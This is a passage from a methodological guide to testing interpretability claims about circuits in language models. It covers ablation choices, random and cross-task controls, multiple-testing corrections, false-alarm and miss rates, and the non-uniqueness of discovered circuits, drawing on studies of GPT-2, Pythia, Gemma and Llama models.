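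The choice of replacement also changes which components look important. Li and Janson used each method to rank the model's heads and MLP blocks by how much damage ablating them did. They then compared these rankings with one from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for ablation with the constant that does the least damage.

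The choice of ablation can also change conclusions about whole circuits. When the best constants replaced everything outside the circuit, the IOI circuit that researchers had found by hand was fairly close to the best circuit of its size, which had 29% less loss. With mean, resample or counterfactual ablation, some circuits with fewer edges had 84% to 85% less loss than the one found by hand.

The same ablation method can insert different values for target and control heads. Mean ablation replaces each head's output with that head's own average, but the averages for target and control heads should come from the same prompts. In resample ablation, both should take their outputs from the same substitute prompts. In optimal ablation, the researcher searches for the least harmful constants. This search has to be as thorough for every control set as for the target set, and it should use different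 prompts from the test. Otherwise ablating the target set will look less harmful just because its constants are better.

Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I5 — Confound Control*, part of an online specification for evidence about circuits, asks researchers to compare mean, zero and resample ablation. If all three do similar damage, the criterion treats one side effect as ruled out: disruption of later components by the average output itself. Trying several methods is good advice, but Li and Janson's figures suggest that the damage will usually differ between methods even for ordinary components. A better check is whether the target set still stands out from its controls under each method. Huang used only zero ablation, so the audit doesn't show whether its five heads would pass this check.

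### Prompts that are not independent

To estimate how much the five heads' effect would vary with new prompts, Huang resampled the 100 held-out prompts 2,000 times and got a 95% confidence interval of 0.353 to 0.474 nats. Each prompt had its own random words, so it was reasonable to treat the prompts as independent. But they all had the same format, so the interval applies only to prompts in that format.

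Xu's sequence task has 118 prompts, each with five consecutive items. Judging by the ranges Xu gives, 94 of them must be runs of numbers, such as 31 to 35, and only seven are about days of the week, so the average mostly reflects how the model counts. Neighbouring number runs also share four of their five items, so resampling the 118 prompts as if they were independent would give a confidence interval that is too narrow.

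When prompts come from templates, the researcher can average the effect within each template and then resample whole templates. This works poorly with only a few templates. Suppose the target set does more damage than the average control in every template. If the difference were equally likely to have either sign, this would happen by chance once in 1,024 times with ten templates, but once in eight with three, and adding hundreds of prompts from the same three templates would not lower that probability.

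The target and control ablations should be run on the same prompts. Some prompts are easy to disrupt no matter which components are ablated, and subtracting the controls' effect from the target's on each prompt removes much of this variation between prompts.

### Correcting for many tests

If a researcher runs independent tests on 20 circuits at the 5% level and none of the circuits is special, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less than that number, and so on, stopping at the first result that is not significant after correction.

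Both corrections increase the number of controls that a study needs. For m tests at a significance level of α, a result can survive the Bonferroni correction only if

B ≥ m/α − 1

Twelve tests at the 5% level need at least 239 controls each, and 100 tests need 1,999. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 sets of heads by stopping them from attending to the image. Two sets lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.116 and 0.126, while their controls had almost no effect. With 250 controls each, their p-values were 0.004, which Holm's correction raised to 0.048. Both effects were at least 17 standard deviations above the controls' average, so the corrected values make strong results look marginal. With 1,000 controls, they would have been 0.012.

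The other ten sets had only 20 controls each. Several had larger effects than all 20 of their controls, which gives a p-value of 0.048, the lowest possible with 20 controls, but correction raises that to at least 0.48. None of the ten sets could have passed, however large its effect, so their failure isn't evidence against them.

P-values of zero are especially harmful here, because multiplying zero by the number of tests still gives zero. Phipson and Smyth describe a study that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random shuffles each and calculates each p-value as k/B. Even if no gene responds, about 30 will have a p-value of zero, and no correction can remove these false positives.

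When researchers test thousands of candidates, they often accept some false positives and limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among their findings. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this when testing which of 512 features of Pythia-70M help to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Its method, knockoffs, creates an artificial copy of each feature that has the same correlations with the other features but no additional information about the reviews. A classifier then receives the real features and the copies together, and a real feature counts only if its weight exceeds its copy's by a large enough margin.

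At a target rate of 10%, 129 features passed, so about 13 of these might be false positives. The 10% limit applies to the average over many repetitions, not to any one list, so it doesn't support Enkhbayar's claim that at most 10% of the 129 are false. A real but weak feature can easily fail the test, so the paper's conclusion that the other 383 features are noise doesn't follow either. The test also measures only association with the reviews' labels, so researchers would still have to ablate the features to learn whether the model uses them.

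The count of tests should include every circuit, task, measure and ablation method that could have produced the headline result. Researchers can keep this count small by naming one main test in advance and presenting the others as checks.

### What to report

- Where in the network the code replaces activations, and a test showing that it changes only the intended components.
- The replacement value, which prompts it came from, and the result with at least one other method.
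- The intact model's score, and a continuous measure such as log-probability alongside accuracy.
- Whether the effects come from joint ablation or from averaging single components.
- How many different control sets were possible, how many the study used, and how many matched or beat the target set.
- The target's effect, the controls' mean and 5th to 95th percentiles, and the difference in the original units.
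- The number of prompts and templates, and a confidence interval that allows for prompts from the same template.
- The number of tests, including unsuccessful ones, and the p-values before and after correction.

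## Testing whether the effect is specific to the task

A circuit can beat its random controls even if it isn't specific to the task it is named after. Suppose every computation in a model depends on the same five heads. Ablating them will do far more damage than ablating five random heads from the same layers, on both old and new prompts. Searches for the heads behind addition, copying and grammar will all find these five. *The Neuroscience Lens*, an online guide to evidence about circuits, compares such components to a factory's power line, which isn't part of any particular manufacturing process even though cutting it stops production.

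Random control sets can't reveal this problem, so the comparison has to use other tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, therefore lists a specificity test separately from the necessity and sufficiency tests, which use random sets.

### Two baselines from other tasks

A researcher can measure how the same ablation affects other tasks, or ablate other tasks' circuits and measure the effect on the original task. Each baseline can mislead when used alone, as these invented accuracy drops show.

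| Situation | Copying circuit ablated: copying | Copying circuit ablated: addition | Addition circuit ablated: copying | Addition circuit ablated: addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying is easier to disrupt | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| The copying circuit is larger | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Both circuits are specific | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

If copying is easier to disrupt, ablating either circuit harms copying more than addition. If the copying circuit is larger, ablating it harms copying more than ablating the addition circuit does, but it harms addition just as much. Researchers can detect both problems by measuring performance drops on both tasks after ablating each circuit.

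Neuropsychologists call the pattern in the last row a double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the classic example: damage to Broca's area impairs speech production, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension. The traditional inference from this pattern assumes that the mind consists of separate modules, an assumption many researchers dispute. Roll and colleagues mention a 1993 study by Plaut and Shallice, in which damage to a small neural network without separate modules still produced a double dissociation. The pattern therefore shows that two sets of components contribute differently to two tasks, but it doesn't show that the network has a separate part for each task.

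### Circuits for six tasks

Li and Subramani compared circuits for six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the IOI task, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects (CopyColors), and the easy and challenge versions of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

Li and Subramani estimated how much each component mattered with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP. For each of 1,000 examples, they kept the top 10% of components. A task's circuit consists of the components they kept for at least half of its examples. They built circuits of heads and whole MLP blocks, then circuits of individual MLP neurons. They zeroed each circuit and measured the effect on 200 held-out examples.

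Let Δ(A, B) be the drop in accuracy on task A when they ablated the circuit for task B. The specificity gap is

gap(A) = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the other five tasks

A gap of zero means that ablating a task's own circuit harms the task no more than ablating another task's circuit. The table gives averages over all tasks and models, with gaps in percentage points. Necessity is the score against type-matched random controls.

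| Circuits | Necessity | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The first row shows that a necessity test provides little evidence about specificity. These circuits had the highest average necessity, but ablating another task's circuit did almost as much harm. The necessity average of 0.56 is also probably inflated, because the circuits left too few MLP blocks for matched controls. The RelP gap averaged 5.4 points, but it was about 13 points in the two Gemma models and between −1.0 and 1.1 in the other three. The choice between zero and mean ablation made little difference. The accuracy drops under the two methods had correlations of 0.97 for heads and blocks and at least 0.80 for neurons.

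The circuits of heads and blocks were not specific to their tasks, largely because circuits for different tasks contained many of the same components. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. With EAP-IG, circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. Circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task. In the Gemma models, the EAP-IG circuits for Boolean logic and IOI were identical. Neuron circuits for different tasks overlapped by at most 0.19, except those for the two ARC tasks, which overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56.

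A gap near zero could also arise because the ablations were too destructive. Every EAP-IG circuit of heads and blocks contained more than half of its model's MLP blocks, and a model without them may fail at every task. Li and Subramani partly addressed this by ablating only the components in one task's circuit that were not in another's. For five of the six tasks, this harmed other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, or more. For the sixth, addition, it removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

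The neuron circuits differ greatly in size, which complicates the gaps for single tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, the ARC Challenge circuit has about 170 neurons and the CopyColors circuit about 6,900. A large circuit has an advantage because the circuits it competes with are smaller. Suppose each drop were just the sum of a task's fragility f and a circuit's general destructiveness s:

Δ(A, B) = f(A) + s(B)

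The fragility then cancels within each task's gap, which becomes s(A) minus the average s of the other circuits. These differences sum to zero over the six tasks, so the average gap is more trustworthy than any single one. The ARC Challenge result is still convincing, because ablating the task's own neurons removed more than half of the accuracy, while ablating other tasks' circuits, which were on average 15 times as large, removed less than a third.

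Two tasks, IOI and Boolean logic, did not fit the pattern for neurons. Ablating the IOI neuron circuit left accuracy on IOI unchanged. An experiment with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Removing the 256 features that most IOI examples shared had no effect on accuracy, but removing each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. On Boolean logic, some models were barely better than guessing, so ablation could not lower their accuracy much.

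The neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks than the head and block circuits, but they captured only a small part of the computation on each example. The median share of an example's important neurons that belonged to the task's circuit was about 4%, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and blocks.

### A comparison task that the model cannot do

Huang tested specificity by measuring the effect of the same ablation on another task. Ablating the five chosen heads of GPT-2 small one at a time lowered the log-probability of the right answer by an average of 0.412 nats on copying and about 0.273 on addition, a difference of 0.139. For random sets of five heads, the difference averaged 0.011, and the p-value was 0.078. Huang then ran a larger version with 500 examples per task, after committing to report the result whatever it was. The difference fell to 0.056 and the p-value rose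 to 0.274. The heads clearly matter for copying, but the evidence that they matter more for copying than for addition is weak.

Addition was a poor comparison task because GPT-2 small got none of the problems right, so ablation could not lower its accuracy. If Huang had used accuracy, any heads whose ablation reduced it on copying would have looked perfectly specific to copying.

Log-probability can still change, but here it doesn't measure the model's ability to add. The right sums had an average log-probability of −7.44 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.06%. An ablation could change this average by making numbers in general more or less likely. General damage that spreads the model's probability more evenly could raise it.

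The addition task also made the test noisier. The middle 90% of random sets spanned 0.146 nats for the effect on copying and 0.293 nats for the difference between copying and addition. In DistilGPT2, the difference was 0.492 nats, with a p-value of 0.001. But that model also got every addition problem wrong, so its result doesn't show that the heads matter more for copying than for another task the model can do.

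### Choosing tasks of similar difficulty and format

Comparison tasks that are too easy cause a similar problem. Suppose the model's margin for the right answer is normally distributed across prompts with a standard deviation of 1, and an ablation lowers every margin by 1.

| Average margin before ablation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 50% | 34 points |
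| 3 | 99.9% | 97.7% | 2 points |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1 points |

The ablation does the same damage to all three tasks, but it looks specific to the one of medium difficulty. Brain researchers face the same problem. *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research* warns that magnetic stimulation of a brain region may seem to spare a control task only because that task is less sensitive. *Meta-analysis of Face Perception in Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* found that 39% of face perception tasks without emotional content were close to ceiling, compared with 23% of the emotional ones.

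Psychologists sometimes check for this by calculating a task's discriminating power, which is the variance of its scores multiplied by their reliability. *The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition* calculated it for a verbal and a spatial memory task, and treated the tasks as equally sensitive because their values, 33 and 49, did not differ significantly. With only 24 participants, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the tasks were equally sensitive.

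Researchers can measure sensitivity more directly by ablating the same random control sets on both tasks. If the controls lower accuracy by 4 points on one task and 12 on the other, the second task is more sensitive to general damage. Choosing prompts on which the intact model has similar margins for both tasks should reduce this gap. Researchers can also calculate the difference in effect between the tasks for each control set, as Huang did, and compare the target set's difference with that distribution.

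If the target task is multiple choice and the comparison tasks are not, a circuit that only handles answer letters will look specific to the target task's subject. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) used four closely related tasks to separate format from ability.

| Input | Output | Calculation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 * 1 + 3 | 5 | yes |
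| two times one plus three | five | yes |
| 2 * 1 + 3 | two times one plus three | no |
| two times one plus three | 2 * 1 + 3 | no |

Researchers extracted a circuit for each task and tested whether it was sufficient for the others. The circuits for the two calculation tasks overlapped relatively heavily and supported similar sets of tasks, although one task used symbols and the other used words. The circuits for calculating an expression and for spelling it out were much less alike. This contrast is better evidence of a circuit for calculation than a comparison with an unrelated language task would be.

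Circuit size affected this test too. When Kisako and colleagues kept the top 2.5% of edges for every task, the spelling circuit in Llama-3.1-8B also did reasonably well on arithmetic. They suspected it contained edges that spelling didn't need. Using the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness on its own task reduced this transfer. They also caution that low overlap doesn't prove circuits are independent, because several tasks may depend heavily on the same few edges.

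The comparison tasks should include some that are closely related to the target task and some that are distantly related. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Average accuracy was similar across domains, at 81% to 85%. In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, they replaced the activations of the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for one task, then tested the model on another. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks came from the same domain, but by 2.5% when they came from different domains. A researcher who compared only distant tasks could have mistaken neurons that serve a whole domain for neurons that serve one task.

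Averaging over close and distant tasks hides this distinction. In Li and Subramani's study, one of the five comparison circuits for ARC Easy came from ARC Challenge, which is nearly the same task. If ablating that circuit did as much harm as ablating ARC Easy's own, a 40-point gap against each of the other four would shrink to an average of 32 points across all five. Reporting each comparison task separately avoids this.

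Sometimes one task contains another. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) studied a pair of tasks in which a network compares two stimuli, at once in one task and after a delay in the other, so the second also requires memory. Ablating the components that make the comparison should harm both tasks, while ablating those that hold the memory should harm only the delayed one. A researcher shouldn't expect a double dissociation here, and its absence wouldn't count against either circuit.

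### Unit tests for mechanisms

Programmers use unit tests to check that a small piece of code does what it should and nothing else. *When Circuits Are Too Broad*, a 2026 proposal, applies the idea to claims about circuits and features. Its four tests could work as follows for heads that supposedly copy a word from earlier in the prompt:

- **Nuisance rewrites.** The researcher changes details that shouldn't matter, such as the punctuation or the particular words. Ablating the heads should still harm copying.
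- **Matched negatives.** The researcher uses prompts that look almost the same but contain nothing to copy. Ablating the heads should barely change the output.
- **Off-target damage.** Ablating the heads should do little harm to other tasks.
- **Baselines with the same budget.** Ablating the heads should have a better balance of effects than a cheap alternative of the same size, such as ablating the five heads with the largest outputs.

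Matched negatives are especially useful because they keep the format nearly constant. They can show that heads respond to a list of words whether or not the model has to copy one.

The proposal also involves varying the strength of the intervention, for example by multiplying the heads' outputs by 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and plotting the effect on the target task against the off-target damage. The resulting curve is called a specificity frontier. Suppose a researcher ablates each of two circuits just enough that other tasks lose 5 points, and copying accuracy falls by 30 points for the first circuit and 12 for the second. The first circuit is more specific, even if fully ablating the second does more damage to copying. The evidence for the protocol is still limited to a controlled case study and a small pilot on DistilGPT2, which found failures involving particular words and negation that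 were not visible from the effect on the target task.

Loss on ordinary text is a convenient measure of off-target damage. At an early stage of training in the *Spectral Probe-Circuits* experiment, ablating the four target heads cut task accuracy from 0.982 to 0.396 and raised the loss from 3.469 to 3.567. Ablating either of two control sets raised the loss to about 3.51 without lowering accuracy. The target heads' ablation therefore did slightly more general damage than the controls, but not enough to explain the drop in task accuracy. However, serious damage to a rare ability may barely change the average loss. If a task accounts for 1% of the text, raising its loss by 3 nats adds only 0.03 to the average, so researchers still need to test specific tasks.

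### When shared components are reusable machinery

A circuit may lack specificity because the model reuses components across tasks, not because the search failed. Li and Subramani suggest that training may favour general operations that many tasks can use, such as retrieving a relevant item from the prompt, and that this reuse could help models generalise. They cite a 2024 study by Merullo and colleagues, who found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's IOI circuit were also in the model's circuit for identifying the colours of objects.

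Given this reply, researchers can still claim that a component performs a real operation the task needs, but not that it belongs to a mechanism for that task alone. A researcher who finds the same MLP blocks in every circuit can't call them the addition circuit, even if addition is impossible without them.

The reuse claim needs its own specificity test, because a component that performs a shared operation should matter more for some tasks than for others. The researcher has to name the operation and predict which tasks need it. Ablation should harm those tasks and have little effect on tasks of similar difficulty that don't need the operation. Han and colleagues' results fit this pattern for whole domains, but they don't identify the operations that tasks within a domain share. If ablation harms every task, the component may perform an operation they all need, or removing it may disrupt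 everything downstream.

Li and Subramani examined the 17 components that all six EAP-IG circuits share in Llama-3.2-3B. Fourteen are MLP blocks, which they did not analyse further. The other three are attention heads. One directs 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text, which carries no information about the task. Another directs 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the truth values in Boolean expressions and 47% to the names in IOI sentences. This second head may plausibly perform an operation that several tasks reuse, but its attention pattern doesn't show what it does with the information it reads.

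When several tasks reuse a component, researchers also can't assume that changing it will alter only one behaviour. Li and Subramani point out that methods for editing a model's factual knowledge often modify whole weight matrices, and may affect other behaviours if many tasks use the same matrices. The researcher has to measure the damage to other tasks directly, whatever the reason the tasks share the component.

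## Checking the test itself and what a pass leaves open

An ablation test can pass a set of components that has nothing to do with the task (a false alarm) or fail a set that the task depends on (a miss). Researchers can measure how often each error happens by running the test on cases where they already know the answer, as Gotelli did for nine ways of shuffling tables of where bird species occur.

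### Counting false alarms and misses

Suppose a researcher wants to test a set of five heads at the 5% level. To count false alarms, the researcher runs the same test on 200 sets of heads known to be irrelevant. If the test is sound, about 10 should pass, and the number will be between 4 and 16 in 97% of such checks. If 60 pass, the false-alarm rate is around 30%, and a pass for the five heads means little.

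The irrelevant sets have to resemble the target set in the ways that might cause a false pass. If the researcher draws them the same way as the controls, about 5% will pass however poor the matching is, because each set is equally likely to take any rank among the controls. That check can only reveal errors in the code. Irrelevant sets with three heads in layer 0 would show whether a set can pass just because it contains early heads.

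It is also hard to be sure that a set is irrelevant. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads, and 64% of random sets of five include at least one of them. Shuffling the labels avoids this problem. The researcher repeats the search on 200 shuffled datasets and tests whatever it finds, so every pass is a false alarm. This can take a lot of compute. The circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* took about ten GPU-hours each, so 200 such searches would take about 2,000.

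A researcher can measure how often the test misses an effect by adding one of known size to random sets of heads. Huang's stored table of single-head effects makes this easy. The middle 90% of random sets had average effects between −0.033 and 0.113 nats, so a set needs an average of about 0.113 to pass at the 5% level. Adding 0.146 nats to every head's effect would make 95% of random sets pass, and the test would miss the other 5%. Adding 0.05 would be enough only for sets that started above 0.063. These additions don't imitate backup heads or other interactions, so a network with a known mechanism is a more realistic check.

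*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) applies both checks to a method that looks for types of question on which a language model makes unusually many errors. The method sets its threshold using decoys, which are artificial question types unrelated to the errors. The study shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that any pattern the method found was false. On one benchmark, the method confirmed at least one false pattern in 8.4% of shuffles with 100 decoys and in 3.7% with 1,000. The study then simulated a question type with a higher error rate than the 40% elsewhere. The difference had to reach 36 to 47 percentage points, depending on the dataset, before the method confirmed it about 80% of the time, so finding nothing with this method rules out only very large differences.

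Both counts matter, because a test can have the right false-alarm rate and still miss most real effects. *Beyond χ²* (2026) ran several statistical tests on 1,000 simulated experiments with no real effect. All of them had the right false-alarm rate, except one that was slightly too cautious with small samples. The paper notes that tests with equal false-alarm rates can differ in power.

### Seventy-five circuits that all passed

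*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether models use different components to copy rare words and common ones. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model has to predict the target. There are five conditions: the words come from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four. The researchers searched for a circuit in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, under each condition. They ran each search three times with new data, which gave 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, removes an edge whenever doing so barely changes the output.

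Each circuit beat all 100 random edge sets of its size and was necessary for the task, since removing it cut accuracy to 0.44% or less. The circuits also looked specialised, because in every model those from the same band shared slightly more edges than those from different bands. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them.

To see whether the differences mattered, the researchers started from the core of edges shared by all five conditions. They added the edges found for only one band, then measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others. For comparison, they added the same number of random edges. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

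| Model | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands | Gain from random edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 12.2 | 9.9 | 1.4 |
| Pythia 160M | 30.4 | 28.2 | 2.8 |
| Pythia 410M | 45.0 | 43.4 | 2.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 51.3 | 48.5 | 2.7 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 75.6 | 73.3 | 1.0 |

Specialised edges should help mainly on their own band, but 81% to 97% of the gain from these edges carried over to the other bands. Most of them weren't stable either, since 87% to 93% turned up in only one of the three searches on their band. A comparison with random edges could not have revealed the lack of specialisation, because these edges helped far more than random ones.

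The edges still had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own band. The paper's explanation, that this comes from resample ablation, is doubtful. It relies on the advantage not being significant under zero or mean ablation. Under zero ablation, the added edges raised accuracy in the three largest models by less than half a point on any band, so there was almost nothing to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger, at 5 to 7 points, but too noisy to be significant. The circuits are largely interchangeable, but they may still be slightly specialised.

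### A positive control with two known rules

A method that finds no specialisation may be unable to detect it. The researchers therefore trained ten small transformers on prompts that start with one of two cues. After one cue, the model has to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. After the other, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt except the final query token and look up the answer in a table it memorised during training.

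Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers impaired copying but not recall, and ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. These results were evidence, independent of the circuit search, that the two rules relied on different components.

The researchers then ran their usual search and transfer test on the six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, and circuits for different rules by 0.21. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with an average transferred gain of −6%, compared with 81% to 97% for the frequency bands. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they exist.

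Six successes out of six don't rule out misses, because a method that detected only 61% of such cases would succeed six times in a row 5% of the time. The planted difference was also extreme, with one rule depending on attention and the other on MLP blocks. For subtler specialisation, the paper's transfer test had an estimated 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model.

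### How extra edges inflate accuracy

Many studies score a circuit more generously than its edge list justifies. If the circuit contains one outgoing edge from a component, they keep all of that component's outgoing edges. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 145 outgoing edges, so a circuit that includes only one of them is scored with the other 144 intact.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured the effect of this rule on the core of edges common to all conditions. In Pythia 1.4B, keeping only the core's own edges gave about 12% accuracy. Keeping every outgoing edge from the same components raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. The smallest increase, in Pythia 70M, was 22 points.

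Random controls benefit from the generous rule too. A random 2% of GPT-2 small's edges has about a 95% chance of including at least one edge from any given first-layer head, and the rule would then keep all of that head's connections. Researchers have to score the target and the controls the same way. If the claim is about particular edges, they should keep only those edges.

### What a test that everything passes can tell us

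How much a pass supports a claim depends on how often false claims pass. If a test passes 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones, a pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. If it passes all true claims and 95% of false ones, a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.05.

Beating random edges is therefore almost no evidence that a circuit is specialised for rare words, because the circuits pass whether or not they are specialised. It is good evidence that the search found edges the task needs. The comparison can also reveal a failed search. In the same study, EAP-IG circuits matched in size to ACDC's recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy in all but the smallest model, which some random sets might equal.

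Punzo and colleagues also used a baseline that was easy to beat, since their animacy circuits scored 86 to 94 percentage points higher on faithfulness than random edges. They derived the circuits from pairs of prompts such as "The bridge was inspected by the" and "The bridge was flooded by the", where the verb determines whether a person or a thing should follow.

For a harder comparison, they removed the 20 top-ranked edges, then separately removed other sets of 20 from those ranked 21st to 200th. Removing the top 20 reduced faithfulness to between 0.01 and 0.06 in the four models. No other set they tried reduced it below 0.58. This shows that the damage is concentrated in very few edges, which the comparison with random edges could not show.

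However, those edges may not be where the model works out what should follow. The two prompts differ only in the verb, so any edge that carries the verb into the rest of the network will look essential. The connection from the input to the first MLP block was among the highest ranked. The same problem affects their search for a backup circuit. After they removed the original circuit, a new search found nothing with a faithfulness above 0.001, but a backup could not have worked if it needed the removed edges to get information about the verb.

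The circuits also transferred unevenly. When Punzo and colleagues changed both the sentences and the expected answers, the full models still scored 84% to 94%, while the circuits scored 5% to 52%. They conclude that they found a robust circuit for the behaviour, "but not *the* circuit for animacy".

### Many circuits for one task

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found 85 perfect circuits in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers tried every possible subnetwork and kept those that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. On average, a circuit had 536 interpretations consistent with its activations, which makes 45,543 explanations in all, most of them incompatible with one another.

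Some of the 85 circuits may just be smaller ones with harmless connections added, but choosing the smallest circuit still did not leave a single explanation. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, so we can't simply extrapolate these counts to language models.

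Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same problem in GPT-2. They searched for a set of edges that could complete the IOI sentences with every other edge zeroed, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first set. With either set, GPT-2 ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. The two sets have 1,158 and 1,289 edges but share only 96.

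This overlap is twice what chance would produce, despite the penalty, though the paper describes it as close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges. The circuits also don't seem to be independent backups. Removing either one from the full model cut accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing between the two names, even though more than 90% of the other remained. The model may need the shared edges, or the remaining components may interfere with the surviving circuit. The search also rewarded sets whose removal did damage, so it was unlikely to return a pair that could replace each other.

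Other studies show that a high faithfulness score is weak evidence of which components a model uses. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compares six search algorithms on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The circuit that one of them, CDT, found had a perfect faithfulness score under zero ablation, but none of its top heads were in the circuit that researchers had found by hand. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a search on an equal mixture of two tasks returned a circuit that was faithful to both, so a faithful circuit may contain more than one mechanism.

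Circuits also change when researchers resample the data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran EAP-IG repeatedly on prompts drawn with replacement from the same dataset. The circuits overlapped by 0.561 on average, compared with 0.790 for circuits from newly generated datasets. Surprisingly, the new datasets gave more stable results, so 0.561 may not be typical. Punzo and colleagues used the same method with three sets of prompts and got overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0.

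Variation among circuits is evidence that a task has several good ones only if the circuits are faithful. In one of the models that Méloux and colleagues studied, the IOI circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so their variation shows that the search worked badly.

Non-uniqueness undermines the claims that a search has found *the* circuit for a task, that components outside the circuit play no part, and that two tasks must use different mechanisms because a search returned different circuits for them. It does not undermine the claim that a set of components matters more than comparable sets. If ablating five heads lowers accuracy by 20 points and ablating comparable heads lowers it by 4, that remains true even if another search would have found a different set of five. Chen and colleagues similarly regard a discovered circuit as causally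 relevant, but as one valid set among many.

Several faithful circuits may imply different algorithms, which makes it harder to understand how the model performs the task. A researcher who only wants to predict or change the model's behaviour can still use any circuit that does so reliably.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Non-uniqueness would matter less if researchers could rely on faithfulness to choose the best of several circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* with pairs of circuits of equal size. They called a circuit better if it gave the right kind of answer more often on new prompts, which for most tasks meant the same answer as the full model. They counted a pair as misranked if the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score, which was based on how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's.

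They ran four search methods on four tasks in pretrained language models. Faithfulness measured with resample ablation misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. Across all four methods combined, the misranking rate was 18% with resample ablation, 28% with mean ablation and 41% with zero ablation.

Many of these errors were small. With resample ablation, the circuit ranked higher was worse by 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average, or one or two prompts in a test set of 100, so some of the misranking is probably noise. The measure of which circuit is better also relies on resample ablation, so it doesn't show which circuit the intact model uses. The errors could be much larger with zero ablation. Among circuits the researchers made by editing the known greater-than circuit, zero ablation misranked 53% of pairs, and the circuit ranked higher was worse by an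 average of 26 points.

Geng and colleagues suspected that circuits respond differently to the artificial signals that replace the rest of the model. They took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking and also worked on new prompts. This supports their explanation, but they allowed up to 50 attempts per pair. To interpret the 96, we would need to know how often the same procedure reverses a correct ranking.

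The risk of misranking a circuit and its null baseline is greatest when their scores are close. Misranking is very unlikely to explain an 86-point advantage over random edges, but it could easily explain a two-point difference between a circuit and a well-matched control. When scores are that close, researchers should compare how often the circuit and the control give the model's answers, using more than one type of ablation.

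### Fixed pass marks or calibration

Researchers can use the same pass thresholds for every study instead of measuring error rates. *Internal Validity* requires necessity to be above 0.10 for the circuit and below 0.05 for a random set. The circuit alone must also recover at least 70% of the model's performance on held-out prompts. For specificity, the ratio of the circuit's necessity for its own task to its necessity for a related task must exceed 1.0.

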